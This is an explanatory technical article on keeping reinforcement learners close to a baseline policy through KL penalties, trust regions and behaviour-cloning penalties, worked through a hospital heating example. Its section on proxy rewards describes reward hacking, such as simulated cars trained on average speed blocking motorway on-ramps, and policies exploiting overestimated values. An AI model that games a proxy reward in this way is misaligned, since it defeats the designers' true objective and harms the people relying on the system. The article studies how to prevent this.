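# Keeping a reinforcement learner close to a baseline policy: penalties, trust regions, projections and their safety trade-offs

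## What it means to stay close to a baseline policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program can often start from a controller that already works or from records of people doing the job. This greatly reduces the trial and error needed, but further learning can destroy what was good about the starting point. Some methods therefore limit how far the learned behaviour may move from some existing behaviour while it improves.

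*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system. The current control strategy probably wastes energy, but it keeps the rooms comfortable. A learner could train on the building's logs, then take over the controls and keep learning. Such learners commonly perform worse before they improve, which here would make the wards cold. The hospital needs the rooms to stay just as comfortable throughout while its energy bill slowly falls.

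### The basic quantities

Once an hour, say, the controller observes a *state* s (room temperatures, the weather, the time of day) and takes an *action* a, such as shutting off the boiler until the next hour. It then receives a *reward*, a number that might combine the energy bill with a penalty for rooms outside the comfortable range. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 24 hours away counts 79 per cent as much as an immediate one. J(π) is the average return of policy π.

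Most algorithms work with two further quantities. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives their standard definitions. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *advantage* A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s), the policy's average value in that state. If V is 50 at two in the morning and the action value of shutting off the boiler is 52, the advantage is +2, so shutting it off more often in that state would raise the policy's expected return.

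The learner has to estimate these numbers, usually with a neural network called the critic. It bases its estimate for one state partly on its own estimates for the states that follow. This is called bootstrapping, and it causes an error in one estimate to spread to others.

### Close to what?

Every method here measures distance from a *reference policy*, but different methods use different reference policies, which causes much confusion.

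The policy that the learner stays close to can be fixed. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on recorded data, freezes a copy, and penalises the learner for departing from that copy early in its online learning. The frozen policy can also come from supervised learning. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (2019) obtains one by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions. For the hospital, the obvious candidate is the control strategy already in use. This is its *baseline policy*, the one whose performance the learner should not fall below.

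A learner can also stay close to a dataset. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of records without any new interaction, so it makes sense to keep to actions that appear in those records. The policy that produced the records, called the *behaviour policy*, is often unknown, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods usually have to estimate it first.

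The chosen reference policy can differ from the policy that produced the dataset. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses that case, and its guarantee requires the data to cover the actions that the reference policy takes in the states that matter. For example, a hospital might want to keep its learner close to the manufacturer's recommended schedule, but its logs might come from a caretaker who never followed that schedule. The hospital could not then use the logs to learn what following the schedule would do.

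Datasets also change. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that move to online training without keeping their original data. If they continue behaviour cloning, they copy their own recent and rather narrow experience, and soon lose the original behaviour. Freezing the cloned policy worked substantially better than continued cloning across seven groups of simulated tasks.

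The remaining option is to use the learner's own policy from just before each update as the baseline. This limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move. If each update can shift one percentage point of probability, fifty updates can shift fifty percentage points.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm) uses its "old" policy for two purposes, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) separated in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. The first is to reweight the data when the learner evaluates one policy using data from another, which requires the policy that gathered the data, called the behaviour policy. The second is to keep the learner from changing too quickly, and any recent policy will do for this. To test this, they held data back for several rounds before training on it. With the original algorithm, even a short delay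 hurt performance, whichever policy they used as the old one. With a separate policy for each purpose, average performance on 16 video games hardly fell until the data was about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 steps. *Efficient Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) also separates these purposes, and warns that keeping the learner close to the behaviour policy could return it to a much older and worse version of itself.

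### Measuring the distance

Suppose that in one state, early morning, the learner can either leave the heating on or shut off the boiler for an hour. The reference policy μ shuts it off 1 per cent of the time and the new policy π 10 per cent. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is 10 for shutting off the boiler and 0.91 for leaving the heating on. The usual distances between policies are all averages of some function of this ratio.

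- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ |π(a) − μ(a)|. It gives the amount of probability that has moved, here 0.09.
- KL divergence with the new policy first is KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/μ(a)]. Here that is 0.90 × ln 0.91 + 0.10 × ln 10, or 0.14.
- KL divergence with the reference policy first, KL(μ‖π), swaps the two policies throughout. The same pair now gives 0.07.
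- Chi-squared divergence is the average likelihood ratio under the new policy, minus one: Σ π(a)²/μ(a) − 1, or 0.82.

Now let the shut-off become rarer under the reference policy, while the new policy still uses it 10 per cent of the time.

| Shut-offs under the reference policy | Total variation | KL(π‖μ) | KL(μ‖π) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 99.8 |
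| Never | 0.10 | infinite | 0.11 | infinite |

Total variation barely changes between rows, because about ten percentage points of probability have shifted in each. KL(π‖μ) multiplies the new policy's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and the ratio for a shut-off rises from 10 in the first row to 1,000 in the second. Chi-squared uses the ratio rather than its logarithm, so it grows far faster. Both become infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes, which is useful if the worry is that the learner will do something nobody has tried.

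The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters when the new policy drops an action that the reference policy takes. Suppose the reference policy μ triggers a frost-protection override 1 per cent of the time and the new policy π never does. KL(π‖μ) is then only 0.01, while KL(μ‖π) is infinite. A penalty on KL(π‖μ) therefore barely increases when the new policy loses a rare safety action.

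Papers differ on which policy comes first in the KL divergence. Cho and colleagues put the new policy first, while Hilton and colleagues write PPO's KL penalty with the old one first. Theorists treat the two orders as separate problems, as in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026). The names are less reliable than the formulas. "Reverse KL" usually means KL(π‖μ), but *Less is More* (2026) uses "reverse" for the version with the behaviour policy first. That version is attractive in practice because a learner can estimate it from recorded actions.

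By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. In the boiler example this bound is 0.27 and the actual total variation is 0.09, so the bound can be quite loose. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence, as the bottom row of the table shows.

It also matters whether a limit holds in every state or only on average. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, derives its bound from a KL limit in every state, whereas Cho and colleagues average over states. A divergence of 5 in one state out of a thousand adds only 0.005 to the average, so a limit on the average can allow a large divergence in a rare but critical state, such as a boiler failure.

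All of this compares actions in a given state, but a policy also determines which states come up. The *occupancy measure* captures that. It is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Total variation, KL and chi-squared can compare occupancy measures as well as action probabilities, and the two comparisons can give very different values. With one decision an hour, the old heating controller has a 79 per cent chance of going a whole day without a shut-off, while the new one has an 8 per cent chance. If each shut-off cools the building a little, the new controller will soon be operating at temperatures that were rare under the old one.

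A policy can stay close to a reference policy in its actions and still lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a diabetes simulator. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy stayed close to it action by action, but the patients' typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. Levine and colleagues describe a related problem in behaviour cloning. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states in its data, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where more follow. Guarantees based on closeness in actions therefore need an extra assumption about the environment. Cho and colleagues, for example, assume that small changes in the policy produce proportionately small changes in occupancy.

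### Early degradation and final improvement

Wang and colleagues judge a method by two fractions. Let G₀ be the return of the starting policy, G_worst the worst return during online learning, and G_final the average return over the last 10 per cent of that learning.

Early degradation = (G_worst − G₀) / G₀

Final improvement = (G_final − G₀) / G₀

A controller that starts at 80, dips to 20 and finishes at 100 has an early degradation of −75 per cent and a final improvement of +25 per cent. Neither number means much alone because, apart from noise, a learner that never changes has zero early degradation but also zero final improvement.

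The fractions become very large when the starting return is close to zero, and they change sign when it is negative. If the hospital scored its controller by energy cost alone, a fall from −100 to −150 would come out as +50 per cent. The worst of many noisy returns also tends to get lower as the number of returns grows, even for a fixed policy. The measure does not account for how long a dip lasts, so a single cold hour can score the same as a cold week.

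Cho and colleagues avoid the division by working with success rates. They measure the drop from the initial rate to the lowest one in the first 100,000 online steps, and the average rate over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps. These measures are steadier, but the success rate of a policy that starts near zero can fall only slightly, so the policy will look stable however training changes it.

### What closeness is meant to prevent

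People keep a learner close to a reference policy for three reasons, and a method that addresses one may not help with another.

One danger is wrong value estimates, which Wang and colleagues explain with a toy case. The data identify the best action in the starting state, but another action leads to a state absent from the data. The critic happens to overestimate that state's value because no training example corrected it. This does no harm offline. Once online, the learner tries the other action, reaches the unfamiliar state and bootstraps from the inflated estimate, which makes the bad action look best. Performance drops until enough real returns bring the estimate down and the learner relearns that the original action was best.

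The general problem is *out-of-distribution actions*, which the data rarely or never show in a given state, so their estimated values are unreliable. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated ones. Staying close to the baseline helps because the critic's value estimates are most accurate where the data came from. Cho and colleagues bound the change in the critic's average error between two policies by a constant times the distance between their occupancy measures. The bound therefore ensures accuracy under a nearby policy only if the critic is already accurate under the baseline.

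A learner can also take too large a step, even with a good critic. The exact gain from replacing policy μ with policy π is

J(π) − J(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A^μ(s,a) over the occupancy measure of π

where A^μ is the advantage under the old policy. The average runs over states that the *new* policy will visit, and the learner has data only from the old one. The usual shortcut is to average over the old states instead. For a small change the two averages nearly agree. For a large one, an update that looks like an improvement can be a loss. The *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the shortcut to be reliable.

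The last danger is a wrong reward. Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train on a *proxy reward* that only approximates it. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When trained on average speed alone, the automated cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway ran freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. Staying close to the reference policy helps here because average speed is a good proxy under ordinary driving. They prove a version of this, measuring closeness by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures.

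Unlike the other two dangers, this one can't be removed by more data or smaller steps. A learner with perfect value estimates and reliable updates would still end up blocking the ramps. Keeping it close to its own previous version doesn't prevent this either, since many small steps add up to the same behaviour. The reference policy has to be one whose behaviour people already accept. Language-model developers do not always keep the learner close to such a policy. *GUI-Libra* reports that many training pipelines with automatically checkable rewards drop the KL term for efficiency. It retains the term because its check can confirm that an action is correct but cannot tell whether a different action was wrong.

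The main mechanisms differ in what they limit, in the policy from which they measure, and in whether enough reward can outweigh the limit.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Relative to | How strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Average KL divergence between action probabilities, weighted by a penalty coefficient β | Usually a fixed reference policy | Softly: enough expected reward outweighs it |
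| Behaviour-cloning penalty | Mismatch with recorded actions | The dataset | Softly |
| Occupancy penalty | Change in the states and actions visited | A fixed reference policy | Softly |
| Trust region | KL divergence in a single update | The previous version | Firmly for each update, with no limit on the total |
| Clipped objective (PPO) | The gain from pushing a likelihood ratio outside a narrow band around 1 | The previous version | Softly: going further earns nothing but remains possible |
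| Projection | Departure from an allowed set of policies | Whichever policy or constraint defines the set | Firmly: the nearest allowed policy replaces one outside the set |
| Change only where data is sufficient | Which action probabilities may change at all | The baseline policy | Firmly: everywhere else the baseline stays |
| Capped likelihood ratio in live use | How much more often the new policy may take an action | The baseline policy | Firmly, action by action |

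## How a KL penalty changes the best policy, and when it equals a hard limit

A KL penalty changes the learner's objective from expected reward alone to expected reward minus a charge for distance from the reference policy μ. In a single state, the learner looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖μ)

Here r(a) is the estimated reward of action a and β is the penalty coefficient. When an action also affects later rewards, the critic's action value Q(s,a) replaces r(a). With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, so β is in units of reward per nat. At β = 2, a policy 0.1 nats from the reference needs at least 0.2 more reward than the reference to be worth choosing over it.

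*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) and *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) weight the KL divergence by 1/β, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

### The best policy under the penalty

The probabilities have to add up to 1. To build that in, subtract ν(Σ π(a) − 1) from the objective, where ν is a constant whose value comes out at the end. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

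r(a) − β ln[π(a)/μ(a)] − β − ν = 0

and therefore

ln[π(a)/μ(a)] = r(a)/β − (1 + ν/β)

The bracket on the right is the same for every action. So π(a) equals μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) times a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(a) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(b) exp(r(b)/β)

This is the *exponential tilt* of the reference policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof that it is the unique optimum. The objective's maximum is β ln Z, and any policy π falls short of it by exactly β KL(π‖π\*), which is zero only when π is π\*.

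Most of what a KL penalty does follows from comparing two actions, since Z then cancels:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [μ(a)/μ(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that if two actions have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. An action that the reference takes a hundred times less often than an equally good one stays a hundred times rarer. If the rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the gap. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) mention β = 0.001 as a weak setting in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, however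 high its estimated reward.

### A worked example

Suppose that on a mild morning the hospital's controller can keep the heating as it is, turn it down slightly, or shut off the boiler. The reference policy takes these actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The critic estimates their rewards at 0, 1 and 3. The first two estimates are right, but a shut-off really has a reward of −1 because the wards get cold. The logs contain too few shut-offs for the critic to have learned this. The reference policy's true expected reward is 0.29 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.28.

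At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e³, which gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, 1.689, gives the new policy in the third row below.

| β | Keep | Turn down | Shut off | Estimated reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.391 | 0.037 | 0.501 | 0.354 | 0.05 |
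| 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.823 | 0.348 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.071 | −0.275 | 2.21 |

At β = 2 the true reward rises, because most of the probability that moves goes to turning the heating down, which is a real improvement. The tilt multiplies the weight of shut-offs by 4.5 and the weight of turning down by only 1.6. But shut-offs start with so little probability that they gain less than three percentage points, while turning down gains ten. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 403 and 7.4, and shut-offs dominate. The estimated reward rises with each row down the table, so anyone watching only that number would think training was going well.

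As β falls between those rows, the true reward peaks at about 0.368 near β = 1.34 and drops below the reference policy's 0.28 near β = 0.81. In general, lowering β raises the true reward as long as the estimated and true rewards have a positive covariance *under the current policy*. Here the covariance is 0.17 under the reference policy and −0.18 at β = 1, because at β = 1 the policy takes the misjudged action often enough for the error to dominate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the "hacking threshold".

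Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simpler version of the same problem. A model has one good output and some bad ones with total probability ε, and the learned reward wrongly scores the bad ones γ higher than the good one. In the notation used here, the bad outputs take more than half the probability once β falls below γ / ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. With γ = 3, this threshold is 0.65 when ε is 1 per cent and 0.22 when ε is one in a million, so making the bad outputs ten thousand times rarer lets the designer cut β by only about two thirds.

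Tests on the reference policy's behaviour are also likely to miss the error. In the heating example, the critic overestimates by only 0.04 on average under the reference policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that finding all the errors takes on the order of 1/ε times as many expert checks when outputs are drawn from the reference model as when the sample is designed around the optimised model.

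Some methods raise the reference probabilities to a power before tilting them, which changes how much less likely rare actions are than common ones. *FERPO* (2026) combines a KL limit with a target for randomness, which gives a power below 1. If the two terms have equal weight, the power is one half, and "keep" is only 8 times likelier than "shut off" before the tilt, instead of 70 times. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also allows powers above 1, which make rare actions rarer. In the example at β = 0.5, squaring the reference probabilities would give a true reward of 0.50, compared with −0.275 for the ordinary tilt. Squaring helps here because the error happens to be on a rare action, but it would suppress a good rare action just as much.

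### No coefficient guarantees reference-level performance

A larger β makes the policy safer in this example, but no value of β by itself guarantees that the policy will perform as well as the reference. If the critic's value for the shut-off were 20 instead of 3, every finite β would give a policy worse than the reference, because the harm from extra shut-offs would outweigh the benefit of turning the heating down even at the slightest tilt.

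The penalty guarantees that the best policy's *estimated* reward exceeds the reference's by at least β times the KL divergence, since otherwise the reference would score higher on the objective. The true reward stays at or above the reference's only if the critic's overestimate grows by no more than the estimated gain as the policy moves. At β = 1, the estimated gain is 0.50 and the overestimate grows by 0.44, so the true reward rises by 0.07 (figures are rounded). At β = 0.5, the estimated gain is 1.75 but the overestimate grows by 2.31, so the true reward falls. A guarantee about true reward therefore needs a separate bound on the critic's error, which β does not provide.

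### When the penalty equals a limit

A designer might prefer to set the distance directly, and ask for the highest estimated reward among policies with KL(π‖μ) at most δ. The standard way to solve this is to attach a multiplier to the limit and maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β [KL(π‖μ) − δ]

The term βδ does not depend on the policy, so this has the same solution as the penalised problem. In the example, β = 1 gives the same policy as a hard limit of 0.30 nats. Any other policy within 0.30 nats of the baseline has a penalty no larger than the tilted policy's, so it cannot have a higher estimated reward. If it did, it would score higher on the penalised objective, which the tilted policy maximises.

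Each value of β thus corresponds to a limit, and lowering β gives the best estimated reward at each greater distance from the reference. β is also the rate at which that reward rises as the limit is loosened. Allowing another 0.01 nats adds about 0.01 of estimated reward at the 0.30 limit and about 0.02 at the 0.05 limit. Any limit above 4.6 nats has no effect and corresponds to β = 0, because even a policy that always shuts off the boiler is only 4.6 nats from the reference.

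This argument works because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and KL divergence is convex in them. A learner with a neural network adjusts the network's parameters instead, and neither property generally holds in those. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small problem in which the equivalence fails: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x no greater than some ε below 1. The solution has sin x = ε. If a penalty c sin x replaces the limit, no value of c gives this solution, because for c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which is stricter than necessary.

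### Choosing and adjusting the coefficient

Even where a matching β exists, the designer does not know it in advance, because it depends on the rewards. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where half of a network's parameters had to be switched off, finding such a coefficient took seven complete training runs.

The β that matches a given limit also changes during learning. Suppose the critic's estimates in the heating example double, to 0, 2 and 6. Then β = 1 gives the policy that β = 0.5 gave before, 2.21 nats from the reference, and staying within 0.30 nats would require β = 2. A single bad estimate can do more damage. If only the shut-off's estimate rises, from 3 to 10, a penalty with β = 1 leads to shutting off the boiler 99 per cent of the time. A limit of 0.30 nats holds shut-offs to 16 per cent, and a higher estimate can't raise that share. The true reward would be about 0.15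 under the limit and −0.99 under the penalty, compared with 0.28 for the reference.

In practice, though, the limit usually applies to an average over states, so the policy can still diverge greatly from the baseline in a rare state. The learner will diverge most in the states with the largest estimated differences between actions, and a large overestimate can produce such a difference. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, note that the theory behind trust regions uses the largest KL divergence over all states, whereas the practical algorithms use the mean.

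When the right β is unknown and shifting, practitioners usually adjust it automatically. Schulman and colleagues measure the average KL divergence after each update. If it is more than 1.5 times a target, they double β, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, they halve β. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses this rule, with a default target of 0.02 nats and β kept between 0.01 and 5. For language models, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses a gentler version in which β can change by at most 4 per cent at a time, so doubling it takes at least 18 adjustments.

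Schulman and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive KL penalty coefficients on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. They penalized the KL divergence between the previous and current versions of the policy, KL(old ‖ new).

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No penalty or clipping | −0.39 |
| Fixed β, four values from 0.3 to 10 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
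| Adaptive β, three targets from 0.003 to 0.03 nats | 0.68 to 0.74 |

Using a penalty made a very large difference, but adapting it made little difference in this experiment. The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by 0.02, with only three runs per task. I expect adaptation to matter more where reward scales vary widely during learning, but this experiment didn't test that.

Adaptive coefficients also react late. When the critic's estimates double in the heating example, the rule raises β only after it has measured a divergence of 2.21 nats, and the boiler is off most of the time until the next update. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this lag in the closely related case of limits on safety costs. The multiplier is too small when a violation begins and too large after it ends, so the learner swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour.

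Holding each update to a target KL does not limit the total change if the reference policy also moves. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that with fixed rewards the tilts add up, so K rounds with a refreshed reference are equivalent to one round at β/K. Four rounds at β = 2 would bring the heating controller to the disastrous policy in the last row of the table, although no single round moves it by more than 0.18 nats. A reference that follows the learner slowly has the same weakness. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a running average of the learner's past parameters as the reference, mainly to improve language-model training results. Its equations imply that under a steady push in one direction, the gap between learner and reference settles at a constant size while both keep moving.

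### What changes when the reference policy comes first

The exponential tilt is the best policy when the penalty is on KL(π‖μ), with the new policy first. Penalising KL(μ‖π) instead leads to a different best policy. The same derivation gives

π(a) = β μ(a) / (ν − r(a))

where ν is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward now enters through a reciprocal instead of an exponential.

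A limit on KL(μ‖π) is much worse at holding back the boiler shut-offs than the same limit on KL(π‖μ). At 0.30 nats, the best policy by the critic's estimates shuts off the boiler 28 per cent of the time and has a true reward of about −0.01, compared with 12 per cent and 0.35 under KL(π‖μ). This happens because KL(μ‖π) weights each action by how often the *reference* takes it, so making a rare action common raises the divergence very little.

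Penalising KL(μ‖π) rather than KL(π‖μ) better preserves rare actions that the reference policy μ takes for good reason, such as the frost-protection override, which it triggers 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the critic wrongly estimates the override's reward as −10, against 0 for carrying on as normal. At β = 1, a penalty on KL(π‖μ) cuts the override's probability to about one in two million, while a penalty on KL(μ‖π) cuts it to about one in 1,100.

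A rare action can also be the right one, in which case it helps that the action is easy to promote. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the reference is correct 1 per cent of the time and β is 0.5, its formulas give an optimal success rate of 51 per cent when the reference comes first in the KL divergence and 7 per cent when the new policy comes first. With a much weaker penalty of β = 0.1, putting the new policy first gives the higher success rate, 99.5 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

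The choice of divergence hardly matters when the policies are close, because the two divergences nearly agree there. In the table, the β = 2 policy is 0.05 nats from the reference in one order and 0.04 in the other, but the figures for the β = 0.5 policy are 2.21 and 1.29.

Under a weak penalty, either KL(π‖μ) or KL(μ‖π) can lead the learner to put nearly all the probability on one kind of behaviour, because it is also maximising reward. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore warn against applying to penalties the labels that textbooks often use, "mode-seeking" for KL(π‖μ) and "mass-covering" for KL(μ‖π). These labels describe how a simple policy is fitted: it settles on one of several common behaviours under KL(π‖μ) and spreads out to cover them all under KL(μ‖π).

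The labels do apply to behaviour cloning, which has no reward term. Cloning maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions, which is equivalent to minimising KL(μ‖π), where μ is the behaviour policy and π is the new policy. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) shows the drawback when the data mixes different habits. If one caretaker opens a valve fully and another closes it, a policy limited to a single peak will centre on half-open, which neither caretaker chose. Minimising KL(π‖μ) instead makes the learner pick one of the two habits.

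That order has its own practical difficulty, because computing the penalty requires the probability of the learner's actions under the reference policy. When the reference is a model trained on demonstrations, it can become far too confident. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) policies, shrinking the reference's spread tenfold makes the penalty for the same shift in the average action a hundred times larger. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a reference whose average action achieved 60 per cent of optimal performance. As the reference's spread approached zero, the KL divergence and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed, even though the reference's average action was the same in every run.

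## Behaviour-cloning penalties when learning from recorded data

A hospital that has only its building logs cannot let a learner try out actions. If the critic's estimate for an unrecorded action is wrong, no new data will correct it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*. The critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data, and the learner acts on those values. The most common remedy is to add a term to the learner's objective that rewards copying the recorded actions.

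### How an error on an unrecorded action spreads

Suppose that in state B the logs contain only normal heating, which has a true value of 50. Shutting off the boiler there would be worth −20, but the critic has not been trained on that action and estimates its value at 80. To train its estimate for an earlier state A, which leads to B, the learner adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action at B. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this target should be 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. The learner instead calculates 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2, because the critic's estimate is highest for the shut-off.

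The *recorded* action in A now has an inflated value. The state before A gets a target of 80.4, and the error continues to spread to earlier states. It shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so an error of 30 at B is still about 24 a day earlier. Neighbouring estimates in a neural network also tend to rise together, so the inflated values can push up the estimate for the shut-off, and the cycle can continue without limit.

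This can happen even if the critic's errors aren't biased upwards. If ten unrecorded actions are all worth 50 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the learner will use the highest estimate, which will average about 65. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such optimism can help online, because it leads the learner to collect data where its estimates are poor.

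In one experiment, two learners ran the same algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. One controlled the robot while the other trained on the same records without ever acting. The second did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, a learner given a million steps from an expert soon stopped choosing the expert's actions, and its value estimates diverged.

More data of the same kind does not help much. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained on expert records of a running robot and found that value estimates were large and positive while actual returns were negative, however many records they supplied. Their analysis bounds the error after each round of training by the new fitting error plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state. Training directly reduces the fitting error only on recorded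 actions, so extra records of normal heating provide little information about a shut-off.

### TD3+BC: one extra term

Many algorithms for continuous actions use a second network, the *actor*, to choose actions. The critic's target for state A then uses the action the actor chooses at B. If a cloning term keeps the actor close to normal heating at B, the target will be near 50 and won't include the false 80.

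Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made this change to TD3, an existing algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Their version, TD3+BC, trains the actor to maximise the average over recorded pairs (s,a) of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where λ = α / average |Q(s,a)|

Here π(s) is the single action the actor outputs in state s. A larger α gives the critic more weight and so weakens cloning. The default α is 2.5.

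Dividing by the average size of Q stops the balance from depending on the units of reward. For example, a heating valve's setting might run from −1 (closed) to 1 (fully open). If the critic's estimate rises by g per unit of opening, the best setting is the average recorded setting plus λg/2. When the average value is 50, λ is 0.05, so a slope of 10 puts the best setting 0.25 above the recorded average. Measuring rewards in pence instead of pounds multiplies both the slope and the average value by 100, so the shift is still 0.25, whereas keeping λ fixed at 0.05 would open the valve fully.

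But the normalisation does not correct for a constant added to the reward. Adding 1 to every hourly reward adds 100 to every value at γ = 0.99 without changing which action is better. The average value rises to 150, so the valve now moves by only 0.08.

TD3+BC averaged 65 and plain cloning 40 on 15 datasets of simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. TD3+BC matched the best competing method, which took more than three times as long to train. Cloning alone did almost as well for the running robot on expert data, scoring 105.2 compared with 105.7 for TD3+BC. The gain was largest for a walking robot whose data mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, where cloning scored 12 and TD3+BC 101. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

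### Penalising the actor, the critic or both

TD3+BC penalises distance only when it updates the actor. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already compared that arrangement with a second one, in a framework they called BRAC. With μ as the behaviour policy and D as some measure of distance, both versions train the actor to maximise

Q(s,a) − β D(π(·|s), μ(·|s))

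The version with a *value penalty* also subtracts the distance from the critic's target, which becomes

r + γ [Q(s′,a′) − β D(π(·|s′), μ(·|s′))]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy would take there.

The value penalty makes the learner account for future departures from the caretaker's behaviour. Suppose turning down the heating is common in the logs but leads to low temperatures at which the new policy behaves quite differently from the caretaker. An actor-only penalty does not penalise that first step, whereas a value penalty lowers its estimated value because it includes the later departures.

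Wu and colleagues tested both on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each robot. The data came from partly trained policies with various kinds of added noise. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. For each variant, they tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength and kept the one that performed best when they ran the policies in the simulator.

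*FOCAL* (Li, Yang and Luo, 2020) reports more trouble with the value penalty. Its learner trained offline on several related tasks and had to infer from a few records which task it faced. On a four-legged robot, the value penalty needed a coefficient of a million before training converged, which led to huge negative value estimates and exploding gradients in the critic. At γ = 0.99, a constant penalty at every step adds up to about a hundred times its size, so with that coefficient a distance of 0.01 at each step lowers a value by about a million. With an actor-only penalty on a walking robot, the learned values came close to the true return of about 200.

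The value penalty still worked well enough for Li and colleagues to use it on two of their six tasks. The exploding gradients did the most harm when they were also used to train the part of the network that identified the task, so Li and colleagues trained that part separately. This is a reason to watch the scale of the critic's estimates, but it doesn't contradict the BRAC result for single tasks.

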